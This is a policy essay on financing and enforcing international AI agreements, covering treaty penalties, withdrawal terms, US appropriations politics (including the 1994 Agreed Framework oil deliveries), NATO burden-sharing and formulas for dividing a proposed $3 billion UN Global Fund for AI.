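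This finding supports Downs and colleagues more than Chayes and Chayes, but it does not prove that adding a penalty makes a treaty work. Governments choose which treaties have penalties, and they may include them mainly where they already intend to comply, in which case that intention would explain both the penalty and the result. The sample is also tiny compared with the roughly 250,000 treaties in existence, and it depends on which ones researchers chose to study. A treaty against a rare catastrophe would be especially hard to assess this way, because most years would pass without a catastrophe even if there were no treaty.

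ABC 17 News reports that nine of the twenty trade and finance treaties in the study had formal enforcement. Such treaties worked with or without it, possibly because a country can raise tariffs against one offender and leave its other trade alone, so it doesn't need a committee to target its retaliation. Retaliating against one state would be harder under a global training limit or a common research fund.

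### Penalties for unpaid dues and forbidden training

Under the United Nations Charter, a member that falls behind on its dues loses its vote in the General Assembly when its arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two full years. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which several AI proposals use as a model, has a similar two-year rule. A state that owes $10 million a year and pays half of it would take four years to reach the $20 million limit. If it let its debt grow only to $15 million and then paid every later bill in full, it could keep its vote without ever clearing the debt.

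This penalty falls only on the defaulter, so the other members can punish one state without damaging the organisation. The Assembly can also waive it for a member that could not pay for reasons beyond its control, much as Chayes and Chayes would recommend. But the penalty is mild, even though arrears are certain to be detected. The debtor loses only its one vote among 193 in the Assembly. Votes in the Security Council are unaffected, so a permanent member in arrears keeps its veto.

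The penalties in AI proposals are much harsher. MIRI describes "protective actions" against anyone credibly moving towards superintelligence, whether or not their country has joined the agreement. The coalition would start with sanctions, then move to cyber operations against the project, and finally seize or disable its hardware. In extreme cases, it could destroy models and equipment. States outside the agreement would also lose access to advanced chips and face bans on imports of their AI services. Researchers who broke the rules would risk arrest even if they had moved abroad. An unpaid contribution would not by itself trigger the protective actions, because they respond to dangerous AI development.

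Threats of harsh penalties are not always credible. Sanctions are costly for the states that impose them, and they tend to work better against weak economies than strong ones. MIRI cites North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, built nuclear weapons and kept them despite heavy sanctions. A penalty might be useless if it came after the violator had built superintelligence.

Cutting off the supply of chips has the same timing problem. MIRI points out that a country's existing chips will wear out and become obsolete over the years. But a cluster of 10,000 H100s could pass the MIRI draft's training limit in about a day, as noted earlier. Losing future chips might deter a government that was planning ahead, but it would not interrupt a training run in progress.

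Finke describes proposals in which the parties jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. He does not assume such a system will exist, and without one he expects a great power to comply mainly to protect its reputation, because it would face only minor material penalties. The threat of force is also weaker against a great power. The United States and China might jointly disable a data centre in a small country, but if either attacked a data centre in the other, it could start a war between nuclear powers.

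*Treaty-Following AI* suggests preventing breaches instead of punishing them. States would design their AI agents to follow instructions unless doing so would violate a chosen treaty. If this worked, a state could make a nearly irrevocable promise to share the benefits of AI, because its own agents would refuse to help it break the promise. However, rivals would need to know that the government had not secretly deployed other agents without this restriction. The article focuses on agents that states deploy, setting aside those of private companies.

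### Leaving instead of cheating

A government that no longer wants to comply may be able to withdraw legally. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a state to leave if it explains what extraordinary events led to its decision. Even then, others may not accept the withdrawal. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate.

An AI agreement would have to specify how much notice a departing state must give. Finke recommends four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. He is thinking of a state that wants to leave because a country outside the agreement is catching up, and that needs to start building in time to stay ahead. Roughly seven in ten of the 86 agreements in a study he cites had notice periods longer than four months.

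MIRI is more concerned about what the departing state might do, so its draft would make that state spend twelve months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters and other assets useful for building superintelligence. The coalition could still take protective actions against the state afterwards, so leaving would not free it to build superintelligence. This removes most of the gain from leaving, but a major power may refuse to join on those terms, or may break the exit rules along with the rest of the agreement.

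Leaving a common fund is simpler. The state pays until its notice period ends, and under the general law of treaties it still owes any contributions that were already due. Once it has left, the other members can't demand further contributions or stop it from using any safety research they publish.

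## Who must approve the money at home

A state can fall behind on its payments to a safety fund without anyone deciding to leave it. The officials who negotiate a contribution rarely control the money, and a legislature usually has to approve it again every year. A promise not to do something avoids this problem when it concerns only the government's own conduct. If Presidents Trump and Xi want humans involved in military decisions, as they agreed in Shenzhen, each can order his armed forces to comply.

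### From signature to payment

Suppose the United States signs a treaty that obliges it to pay $200 million a year into an AI safety fund. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023) explains that two thirds of the Senate must first consent, so 34 of the 100 senators can block the treaty. The Senate may also attach conditions, which the president must accept to ratify the treaty. A president can avoid this vote by concluding an executive agreement, which also binds the country under international law.

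Neither route releases any money. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* discusses the Constitution's Appropriations Clause, which allows withdrawals from the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". A federal court observed in 1925 that treaties promising payments were the supreme law of the land but "ineffective to draw a dollar from the treasury", and an appeals court took the same view in 1978. The Supreme Court has never ruled directly on this. In practice, both houses of Congress must pass an appropriation, so the House of Representatives, which has no vote on treaties, can block the payment.

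Politicians have argued since 1796 about whether Congress may refuse to fund a treaty. Alexander Hamilton thought that the House had to fund the Jay Treaty with Britain because the United States had given its word. James Madison replied that a House obliged to carry out every treaty "would have no will of its own". Mulligan notes that no court has settled the question. If Congress refuses, the United States breaks its international obligation, but the fund still doesn't get its $200 million.

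The executive must then spend the money. American law restricts impoundment, which means refusing to spend what Congress has appropriated, but judges are still deciding who can enforce this restriction. According to Bagenstos (2026), the Supreme Court has so far mostly tried to divert spending disputes from the ordinary federal trial courts to a specialised claims court.

In Britain, the House of Commons also votes on spending every year, but the government normally leads the majority there, so it rarely loses. In 2023 ministers could announce £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute without first winning over a rival branch of government. The same control makes it easy for a government to break a promise. In 2021 Britain cut foreign aid from 0.7% of national income to 0.5%, although a 2015 act had made 0.7% a legal target.

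### Fuel oil for North Korea

In October 1994, the United States signed the Agreed Framework with North Korea, accepting a duty to supply resources in exchange for North Korea's restraint. North Korea would freeze, and eventually dismantle, the reactors and related plants that could give it plutonium for weapons. The United States would arrange for two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making weapons material, with the first due in 2003. Until that reactor was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year.

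President Clinton's administration never submitted its nuclear deal with North Korea to the Senate as a treaty, so the deal did not need a two-thirds vote. In the hearing transcript in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *KEDO and the Korean Agreed Nuclear Framework* (1998), the chief US negotiator, Robert Gallucci, said that lawyers used to correct him for calling it an "agreement". The administration still needed money from Congress, and Gallucci recalled asking Congress to help pay for the reactors and failing. South Korea agreed to cover 70% of their estimated cost of $4.6 billion, and Japan promised $1 billion, which left about $380 million unfunded.

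The United States was mainly responsible for the oil. It worked through the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), a consortium it had set up with South Korea and Japan. In 1995 the secretary of state, Warren Christopher, told Congress that he expected the American share to be $20 million to $30 million a year. But the oil cost $67 million in 1996 and $65 million in 1997, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. American diplomats asked 37 countries to help make up the difference, with disappointing results. By July 1998 KEDO was about $47 million in debt.

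KEDO delivered the oil, but often late. It met its October deadline in only one year, 1996. It finished the 1997 deliveries in January 1998 and the 1998 deliveries in February 1999. In some months it sent nothing, while in October 1996 it sent more than a fifth of the year's total. GAO found that North Korean ports struggled with such large loads, and that the resulting delays contributed to about $3 million in extra shipping costs. When KEDO finally gave North Korea a delivery schedule in 1999, it warned that the timing depended on votes in the donor countries' legislatures.

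Senator Craig Thomas, who chaired the 1998 hearing, said as far as he knew Congress had granted every request for oil money in full. He suspected the administration had asked for too little and then hesitated to ask for more, because of Christopher's estimate and the hostility of some members. A sceptical legislature can therefore reduce a payment without voting against it, if officials request only what they think it will accept.

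Congress also attached conditions, offering an extra $10 million in 1998 if other countries matched it. The State Department struggled to find matching donors. The Arms Control Association's *Congress Okays KEDO Funding; Japan Lifts LWR Funding Block* reports that Congress backed away from earlier threats and approved the full $35 million for 1999, but required the president to appoint a North Korea policy coordinator. By January 2002 the oil cost more than $100 million a year, and the Congressional Research Service (2002) still listed finding the money each year among the problems facing American policy.

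North Korea complained about the late oil in 1998 and began maintenance at its frozen plutonium plant. The Agreed Framework allowed this work, but the timing looked like a warning. KEDO's director told the Senate that North Korea was also complaining about American sanctions and the slow progress on the reactors.

The Agreed Framework collapsed after American officials confronted North Korea in October 2002 about a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. KEDO suspended the oil in November. North Korea then announced it would restart the frozen facilities, expelled the inspectors and declared its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, the first reactor was by then at least five years behind schedule.

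Historians disagree about how much the United States was to blame for this. Leon Sigal, who wrote a history of the negotiations, argues that North Korea sought enrichment technology after Washington was slow to keep its side of the deal. The Bush administration treated the enrichment programme as a breach that justified ending the deal. Siegfried Hecker, a nuclear scientist who visited North Korea's facilities, acknowledges the enrichment effort but thinks abandoning the deal over it was a mistake, because doing so freed North Korea to make plutonium again.

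The late oil probably mattered less than the enrichment programme and Washington's reaction to it. North Korea eventually received nearly all the oil due for the years up to 1998, and KEDO's members later chose to stop the deliveries; they did not stop because a legislature withheld the money. Still, the years of delay may have helped North Korean officials argue that Washington would never deliver the reactors.

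A dictatorship can keep a promise to abstain without a yearly vote in parliament, and North Korea kept its known plutonium facilities frozen for eight years. But a dictatorship can also break such a promise in secret, and North Korea was pursuing enrichment during part of that time. The delays in American oil deliveries, by contrast, were visible to everyone.

### Contributions that donors can control

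Governments can avoid falling behind on payments by making them voluntary. *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations* (Graham, 2024) traces how donors came to do this at the UN. First, the organisation used voluntary rather than assessed contributions to expand its technical assistance to poorer countries. Donors could not yet earmark the money, or attach conditions to its use.

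The UN began to relax that rule in the 1960s, after countries such as the Netherlands and Sweden offered money earmarked for specific purposes. They meant this money to supplement the general funds, but later donors used it as a substitute. By 2021 donors had earmarked 61% of the UN's total budget of $60 billion.

A government that earmarks its money decides how it is spent, instead of leaving that to a board on which every country has one vote. Graham thinks earmarking is hard to reverse because donors use it in place of direct aid to particular countries. UN agencies complain that earmarked money is unpredictable and distorts their priorities. In 2018 the UN's members agreed to give more without earmarks, but the unearmarked share of voluntary funding then fell.

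An AI safety fund could face a similar choice. Parliaments might more readily approve grants for projects they had chosen themselves, such as tests of models used in their countries' hospitals. The fund would then have more money but less freedom to spend it on the research its scientific board thought most urgent.

A duty to pay does not guarantee payment. The UN assesses the United States for 26.15% of its peacekeeping budget, but Congress capped the American share at 25% in 1994. On the latest budget of $5.4 billion, the difference is about $62 million a year. The cap, late payments and other withholdings had left the United States owing $2.95 billion for peacekeeping by 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026). It owed another $1.31 billion to the UN's regular budget.

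Congress and the president have both contributed to the recent shortfall. In July 2025 Congress cancelled about $1 billion that it had already approved for accounts that fund the UN and other international bodies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2025). President Trump had asked for the cancellation. In early 2026 he signed a spending bill that, according to the Better World Campaign, an advocacy group, preserved American funding for the UN. But payments still lagged, and in August an American official said they would depend on UN reforms, although the United States was legally obliged to make them. In September the United States paid $725 million, which was enough to protect its General Assembly vote, according to Reuters' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute with the world body*.

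The United States has also left some bodies altogether. It withdrew from the World Health Organization in January 2026, and that month Trump told agencies to stop participating in or funding 66 other international organisations, including the UN climate convention.

These cuts affected some organisations more than others. The administration's budget request for 2026 would have reduced the main account for compulsory dues by 83%, leaving $264 million for organisations that the administration said made America safer, including the International Atomic Energy Agency. An agency that inspected data centres for dangerous AI might therefore find it easier to keep American funding than one that trained officials in poorer countries.

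### What a ban needs at home

A ban on private conduct also needs a domestic law. American courts have suggested that a treaty cannot create criminal penalties by itself, so Congress would probably have to pass a statute before prosecutors could charge a company with training a forbidden model.

The Chemical Weapons Convention went through this process. The Senate consented to it in 1997, and Congress passed the law that put its ban into effect in October 1998, as part of a large spending act. The same act contained the $35 million for North Korea's oil. That money covered one year, and the administration then had to ask for more. The chemical weapons ban was still in force in 2014, when the Supreme Court ruled that it did not cover a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on her rival's mailbox.

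A ban stays in force until a legislature repeals it, but an annual payment stops unless the legislature approves it again. If a payment has a 90% chance of approval each year, independently of other years, it has only about a 35% chance of surviving ten years. A ban with a 35% chance of passing would be as likely to last the decade, provided that nobody repealed it. This example exaggerates the risk to established programmes, whose beneficiaries often lobby to keep them. It also leaves out the cost of inspections. Inspectors' salaries need a vote every year, so a ban can remain law after the money for checking compliance has gone.

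Presidents can sometimes act without a new statute. President Biden's executive order requiring reports on large training runs relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. An executive order needs less approval at home than a treaty, but the next president can quickly revoke it, as President Trump did on his first day back in office.

### Whose opposition matters more

Mancur Olson also explained why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups with little at stake. If the United States spent $1 billion a year on AI safety, it would cost each American about $3, and hardly anyone would write to Congress about that. A strict training limit would cost a few AI developers, chip makers and investors billions each. They already employ lobbyists, and each would have good reason to fight the limit.

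California's experience suggests how strong that opposition can be. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill requiring safety plans for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It was far milder than a ban on training, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. But Anthropic judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, who owns a competing developer, supported it. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a new political group with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation.

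Companies were more supportive of public spending on safety. In October 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic joined more than 60 organisations in asking Congress to give the US AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis. The companies risked little by asking, since the institute could not forbid them to release a model. Congress ended its session without granting the request, so the proposal failed without anyone having to organise a campaign against it.

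Companies might oppose a binding limit less if it also applied to their foreign rivals, because they would be less worried about losing business to them. SB 1047 is therefore better evidence of how companies respond to a local rule than of how they would respond to a treaty. They might also resist a safety fund much harder if it were funded by a special tax on AI developers instead of general taxation.

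Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" over AI. That objection would apply to an agency that enforced a training limit, and probably also to a fund whose board could direct American money.

Company opposition is probably the greater obstacle to passing a strict limit on frontier training. A research budget would provoke less opposition, but it would need support every year from politicians with more popular uses for the money. Domestic politics can therefore explain why governments prefer bans that cost no influential company much, or voluntary grants they can stop, but not why they would prefer a costly training limit to a modest research budget. The MIRI draft could face both obstacles because Congress would have to pass the limit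 over the companies' objections and also pay for any chips the government took.

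## How the cost is divided among states

Legislators deciding whether to approve a contribution usually want to know what other countries are paying. Congress's 25% cap on peacekeeping dues, for example, reflected a view that the United States was paying too much of the total. States that all want a safety fund may therefore fail to create one because they cannot agree on how to divide the cost. Economists have studied this problem most closely in military alliances.

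### Why the largest ally pays most

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser treated an alliance's power to deter attack as a public good. If the threat of American retaliation kept the Soviet Union out of Western Europe, it protected Belgium whether or not Belgium helped pay for it. Each ally considers what the others spend when deciding how much to spend itself.

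Suppose an alliance has two members, with annual incomes of 900 and 100. Each wants the alliance's total defence spending to equal 5% of its own income, because a bigger economy has more to protect. The large member therefore wants a total of 45 and the small one wants 5. Once the large member has spent 45, the small one has nine times the protection it would have bought for itself, so it spends nothing. The large member pays the whole cost even though it has only 90% of the income. If it cut its spending to 40 and left the other 5 to the small member, the small one would still have far more protection than it wanted and no reason to pay.

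Olson had already called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He put the word in quotation marks because it can happen without anyone behaving badly. The alliance also spends too little overall, because the large member ignores how much its ally would benefit from further spending.

NATO's figures for 1964 fitted the theory fairly well. Members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence, from about 9% in the United States to less than 2% in Luxembourg. Portugal was poor and spent nearly 8%, but it was fighting to keep its African colonies, and that fighting did little for its allies.

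Olson and Zeckhauser found a different pattern in NATO's shared airfields and pipelines, where members split the costs by negotiated percentages and smaller members tended to pay more relative to their incomes than larger ones. A state that pays 2% of every project gets a dollar's worth of airfield for two cents, so even a small ally has reason to want more airfields. Olson and Zeckhauser therefore recommended that allies share the cost of each addition to their common defence instead of leaving each member to decide alone how much to contribute.

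Later tests gave mixed results. Todd Sandler and John Forbes (1980) found that the link between a member's size and its burden weakened after NATO changed its strategy in 1967. The alliance began to rely more on conventional forces, which mainly protect the places where they are stationed, so small members had more reason to buy their own. Sandler and Hirofumi Shimizu (2014) found that the link had returned in the 2000s. But Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer (2015) concluded that free riding among America's allies was common and had little to do with their size. Joshua Alley (2021) also found little support for the theory in a much larger set of alliances.

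The United States also keeps forces in Asia and the Middle East for its own purposes, so not all of its high spending is for Europe's benefit. NATO has too few members for statistics to easily separate this explanation from the theory's. The theory fits best where spending buys something everyone shares. In AI, it therefore fits published safety research better than a national testing laboratory, which mostly serves the country that runs it.

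### How NATO's members reached 2%

NATO's defence ministers agreed in 2006 that each member should spend at least 2% of GDP on defence. This is an input target, meaning it measures what a country spends rather than what the money achieves. For years most members ignored it. At a summit in Wales in September 2014, six months after Russia annexed Crimea, the leaders of countries below 2% promised to aim to move towards it within a decade.

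Only three NATO members met the guideline of spending 2% of GDP on defence in 2014. The European members and Canada together spent about 1.4% that year and about 1.7% in 2021, the last year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2025 NATO estimated the figure at about 2.3% and expected all 31 members with armed forces to reach 2%.

Spending rose about twice as much in the four years after 2021 as in the previous seven, although the target was the same throughout. Fear of Russia is the most obvious cause. Poland, Lithuania and Latvia, which border Russian or Belarusian territory, had the highest shares in NATO's 2025 estimates, at 4.5%, 4.0% and 3.7%. Germany set up a €100 billion fund for its armed forces in 2022, and in 2025 it changed its constitution to exempt most defence spending from its borrowing limit.

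American pressure also mattered. During his 2024 campaign, President Trump said he would not protect allies who failed to pay enough, so each low spender risked losing American protection. Olson and Zeckhauser's model leaves out this risk because in it an ally enjoys the common defence whatever it pays. But the increase had begun under President Biden, so Trump's return to office cannot explain all of it.

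The 2% target probably had some effect. Belgium, Spain, Portugal, Italy and Canada all came in at 2.0% in the 2025 estimates, and so many countries would be unlikely to reach the same figure if each had simply bought the defences it thought it needed. Italy got there partly by counting spending it had previously left out, such as on its coastguard, so a target can change what states count as defence spending as well as how much they spend.

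At The Hague in June 2025, NATO's leaders set a goal of spending 5% of GDP a year by 2035. At least 3.5% is for core defence, such as troops and weapons, and up to 1.5% is for related purposes, including protecting infrastructure, preparing civilians for emergencies and strengthening the arms industry. Members must submit annual plans, and the alliance will review the goal in 2029. Only Poland, Lithuania and Latvia were already above 3.5% in the 2025 estimates; the United States was at 3.2%. Spain's prime minister signed the declaration but said 2.1% would be enough for his country.

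The related part of the goal is much easier to meet by relabelling, since a government can describe many bridges and computer networks as useful in a war.

NATO shows that democracies can agree on a high spending target and eventually meet it. But members spend nearly all the money at home, on their own soldiers and often in their own factories. The common budget, which members divide by formula, was only about €4.6 billion in 2025, or roughly 0.3% of what they spent on defence. The United States and Germany each paid just under 16% of it, although the American economy is about six times as large as Germany's. AI safety also has no equivalent of the Russian army, a danger the public can see and that threatens some members much more than others.

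### Four principles for a bill

States that decide to share a cost can choose from several principles. The simplest is equal shares. If all 193 members of the United Nations split $3 billion equally, each would owe about $15.5 million. That is a negligible amount for the United States but roughly a quarter of Tuvalu's annual GDP.

The usual alternative is to divide the cost by ability to pay. The UN's scale of assessments starts from each member's national income, then gives discounts to countries with heavy foreign debts or low income per head. No member pays less than 0.001% or more than 22%. The General Assembly lowered the upper limit from 25% in 2000 after American pressure, so the formula is partly the result of bargaining. Members can still reuse it instead of negotiating a new one, and the Montreal Protocol's fund adapts it for its richer members.

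Another principle is that states should pay according to their responsibility for the risk. In climate policy, a government can point to emissions already in the atmosphere. With advanced AI, most of the feared damage has not happened, so responsibility has to mean something like hosting the computers or companies that could cause it. A country whose citizens misuse a foreign model might also bear some responsibility, but its share would be much harder to quantify.

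The last principle is to charge each state in proportion to the benefit it receives. The research programme described earlier costs 100 and is worth 80 to the largest state and 6 to each of nineteen others, or 194 in total. Under this rule, the largest state would pay about 41 and the others about 3 each. But only a government itself knows how much it values safety, and if its bill depends on what it reports, it has a reason to understate that value.

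Equal shares would also work in that example, since each state would pay 5 and receive at least 6. Many divisions of the cost leave every state better off, so the principles mainly determine who gets most of the gain. This makes agreement possible in theory, but it also gives every government a reason to hold out for a larger share of the gain.

The phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" combines several of these ideas. It comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, which based it on countries' different contributions to environmental damage and also mentioned the technology and money that rich countries have. The climate convention of the same year added "respective capabilities". Poorer countries can therefore take the phrase to mean that those who caused the problem should pay, while richer ones can take it to mean that everyone should contribute what they can.

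The 1992 UN climate convention requires only a fixed list of mostly rich countries to provide finance. China has never been on that list, although its economy is now the world's second largest. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that limited American emissions without also committing developing countries. The 2015 Paris Agreement kept the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" but added "in the light of different national circumstances", and it encouraged countries outside the 1992 list to contribute voluntarily. An AI agreement that copied the list would not require China, one of the two leading AI powers, to pay.

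### Dividing three billion dollars

The UN secretary-general has proposed a Global Fund for AI with a target of $3 billion. The table shows how six rules would divide that sum among states. The shares of GDP and population are rounded, and the UN scale is for 2025–2027. GDP at purchasing power accounts for a dollar buying more in poorer countries.

| Rule | United States | China | India | All others |
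|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $15.5 million | $15.5 million | $15.5 million | $2.95 billion |
| UN scale (22%, 20%, 1.1%) | $660 million | $600 million | $33 million | $1.71 billion |
| GDP at market prices (26%, 17%, 3.5%) | $780 million | $510 million | $105 million | $1.61 billion |
| GDP at purchasing power (15%, 20%, 8%) | $450 million | $600 million | $240 million | $1.71 billion |
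| Population (4%, 17%, 18%) | $120 million | $510 million | $540 million | $1.83 billion |
| AI computing power (75%, 15%) | $2.25 billion | $450 million | Included in all others | $300 million |

Population is a crude measure of benefit, and using it means valuing the protection of a life equally everywhere. GDP would be a better measure if the main danger were economic damage. Dividing the cost by benefit can therefore give the United States a share of $120 million if benefit is measured by population, or $780 million if it is measured by GDP.

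Poor countries would reject equal shares. Among the other rules, the United States would pay least if costs were divided by population, and China if they were divided by computing power. India would prefer the UN scale to either measure of GDP, because the scale's discount for low incomes greatly reduces its share. Most smaller countries would favour dividing costs by computing power. Under that rule, the United States would pay nearly three times as much as under a division by GDP and China would pay slightly less, so the United States would be almost alone in opposing it.

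Outvoting the United States would not oblige it to pay. If it refused, the fund would lose three quarters of its money under the computing rule and about a quarter under the rule based on GDP at market prices. The United States would therefore have the strongest bargaining position under the formula that assigns it the largest share.

The figures for computing power cover only the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, so they may not reflect each country's share of all AI computing power. UN News (2026) took them from a report by the UN's scientific panel on AI, which cited recent estimates. The same percentages appear in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, which uses data on about 500 systems and estimates that they held only 10% to 20% of global capacity in March 2025. If Chinese owners disclose less than American ones, China's true share could be higher.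 If the American share were 65% and the Chinese share 25%, the United States would pay $300 million less and China $300 million more.

Pilz and colleagues also counted machines by location. If an American company builds a data centre in the Gulf, a formula based on location charges the host country. Companies could reduce their home country's share by building abroad. Governments would also have a financial reason to leave chips out of their declarations, which would make a training limit harder to verify. GDP is much harder to hide or move, although it is a poor measure of who creates the danger.

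### A fund without a formula

The proposed Global Fund for AI would use none of these formulas. The High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts appointed by UN Secretary-General António Guterres, recommended the fund in September 2024 "to put a floor under the AI divide", so that every region would have at least some ability to use and adapt AI. UN members took up the idea that month in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on technology policy. United Nations' *Objective 5.9* reproduces the passage, which asked Guterres to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building.

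The word "voluntary" ruled out assessed contributions before anyone had designed the fund. The passage also called for more investment "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy", so governments were not meant to be the main donors.

Guterres replied in July 2025 with the United Nations report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966). It sorts countries into five tiers. Those at tier 0 have few AI specialists, little computing power, unreliable electricity and usually no national AI strategy, while those at tier 4 build their own large models. An initial $1 billion to $3 billion would help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years. A tier 1 country has basic computers in its universities or ministries, a small pool of specialists and some pilot projects in fields such as health and farming.

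Most of the countries eligible at first would be among the 92 that the UN classifies as least developed, landlocked developing or small island developing states. Splitting $3 billion equally among all 92 would give each about $33 million, or about $8 million a year for four years. That could pay for a small national centre and its staff, but not for developing frontier models.

The main ways of raising the money differ in who would pay and in what would become binding.

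| Option | Source of the money | What would be binding |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contributions | Governments and foundations | Nothing before a donor signs an agreement |
| Transaction contribution | Technology platforms, giving 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions | Nothing; the platforms would donate |
| Digital-asset contribution | Cryptocurrency exchanges and similar services | Nothing; the services would donate |
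| Co-financing | Development banks | Repayment of their loans |
| AI development bonds | Investors at first, then donor governments | The donors' pledges, if the bonds follow the vaccine model |
| Debt swaps | Creditor countries, which would cancel debts | An equal investment in AI by the debtor |

Governments would give "based on their capacity to contribute", according to the United Nations report. This is the principle of ability to pay, but the report sets no percentage, so each donor would judge its own capacity.

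Because its rate is so low, the transaction contribution needs a very large base. To raise $3 billion, the platforms would have to include $6 trillion of transactions at 0.05%, or $30 trillion at 0.01%. The report compares the contribution to a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But France and other governments made that charge compulsory, whereas a technology company could leave a voluntary scheme if its rivals stayed out.

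The bonds are the closest option to a funded obligation. Under the vaccine scheme, governments make legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells investors bonds backed by these pledges, which makes the money available at once, and the governments' later payments repay the investors. This nearly doubled the funding of Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, in the scheme's first five years. Joining is voluntary, but governments that join must keep paying, so the UN's mandate does not rule out every binding promise.

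The report also proposes a service that would match poorer countries with offers of training or computing time. Companies might supply these at cost or below market rates in return for access to new markets and skilled workers. Valuing this help would raise the same accounting disputes as valuing climate finance.

A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would guide the fund, and independent experts would assess its investments. The fund would publish its contributions and decisions, and it could close once it had met its goals. These terms should appeal to governments that dislike permanent UN bodies in which every country has one vote. *Financing the AI Triad* (2026), an Oxford white paper, examines nine existing funds, including Gavi and the Green Climate Fund, for further lessons.

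### Three billion sought, none announced

In February 2026, Guterres set the target at $3 billion, the top of the range. He told the AI summit in New Delhi that this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). It is also about 0.01% of American GDP, so a single large government could pay for the whole fund without much strain.

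The fund did not yet exist when governments met in Geneva in July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A reporter asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, how large it would be and when it would start work. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, she replied that it would not be ready by September but that the UN would set it up before the next Dialogue. She said she "cannot speak about numbers" and that "money is hardly the challenge" in a world of billions and trillions.

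In mid-September, dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) still described the fund as one Guterres had called for, and no government appears to have publicly pledged money to it by then. Baerbock's timetable runs until the second Dialogue, which will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

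Other donors have not waited for the UN fund. AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026) reports that the foundation pledged $1 billion that September to improve access to AI. That is a third of the UN's target. Such pledges may help the same countries, but they also let donors pursue the fund's aim while keeping control of the money. China has a similar option in its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

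### Why poorer states ask for capacity

The fund pays for capacity-building because UN members asked Guterres to finance it. In 2024, 59% of them had no national AI strategy, and neither did 84% of the least developed countries. A grant for computers or training gives a country an immediate benefit that its neighbours do not automatically share. Safety research protects a country whether or not its government asks for it, so the government gains little by using its influence at the UN to push for a safety fund.

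UN News reports that companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The government of a country without a large data centre could reasonably argue that the countries creating the risk should pay to reduce it, and that international money for poorer countries should go to schools, hospitals and farms.

In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked the Dialogue to help establish the fund and support technology transfer. It also wanted developing countries to control how others use their national data and to share in the benefits. These requests fit the Dialogue's aim, which the ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency, describes as making AI governance reflect the priorities of all nations and not just the most technologically advanced.

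Richer states have concentrated on other subjects in their own meetings. The G7's discussions in 2026 covered child safety, secure supply chains, sharing information on incidents, and AI infrastructure, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Most of these call for common rules or procedures, and none requires a large payment to poorer countries. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the World Internet Conference, describes differences in development and in governance priorities as obstacles to cooperation.

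The division is only partial. France brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into the G7's discussions. The United Nations report argues that the fund would open new markets to richer countries' companies, and that training legislators and regulators would help poorer countries write AI rules and take part in setting international standards. Part of the money could therefore improve safety. But a regulator in a tier 0 country would mostly learn to oversee systems that foreign companies had already built, and the $3 billion target includes no set amount for making those systems safer.

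## Why rivals hesitate to fund each other's safety work

The rules for dividing the cost of a safety fund all assume that its members want one another's AI to become safer. The United States and China would owe some of the largest shares, and neither can be sure that it wants the other's AI to become safer. Research that makes a model safer often makes it more capable too, and a government may not want to pay to make its main rival's models more capable.

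### Research that also improves the model

One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers and choose the better ones. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Developers use this method to make models follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, but a model that follows instructions is also more useful. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large.

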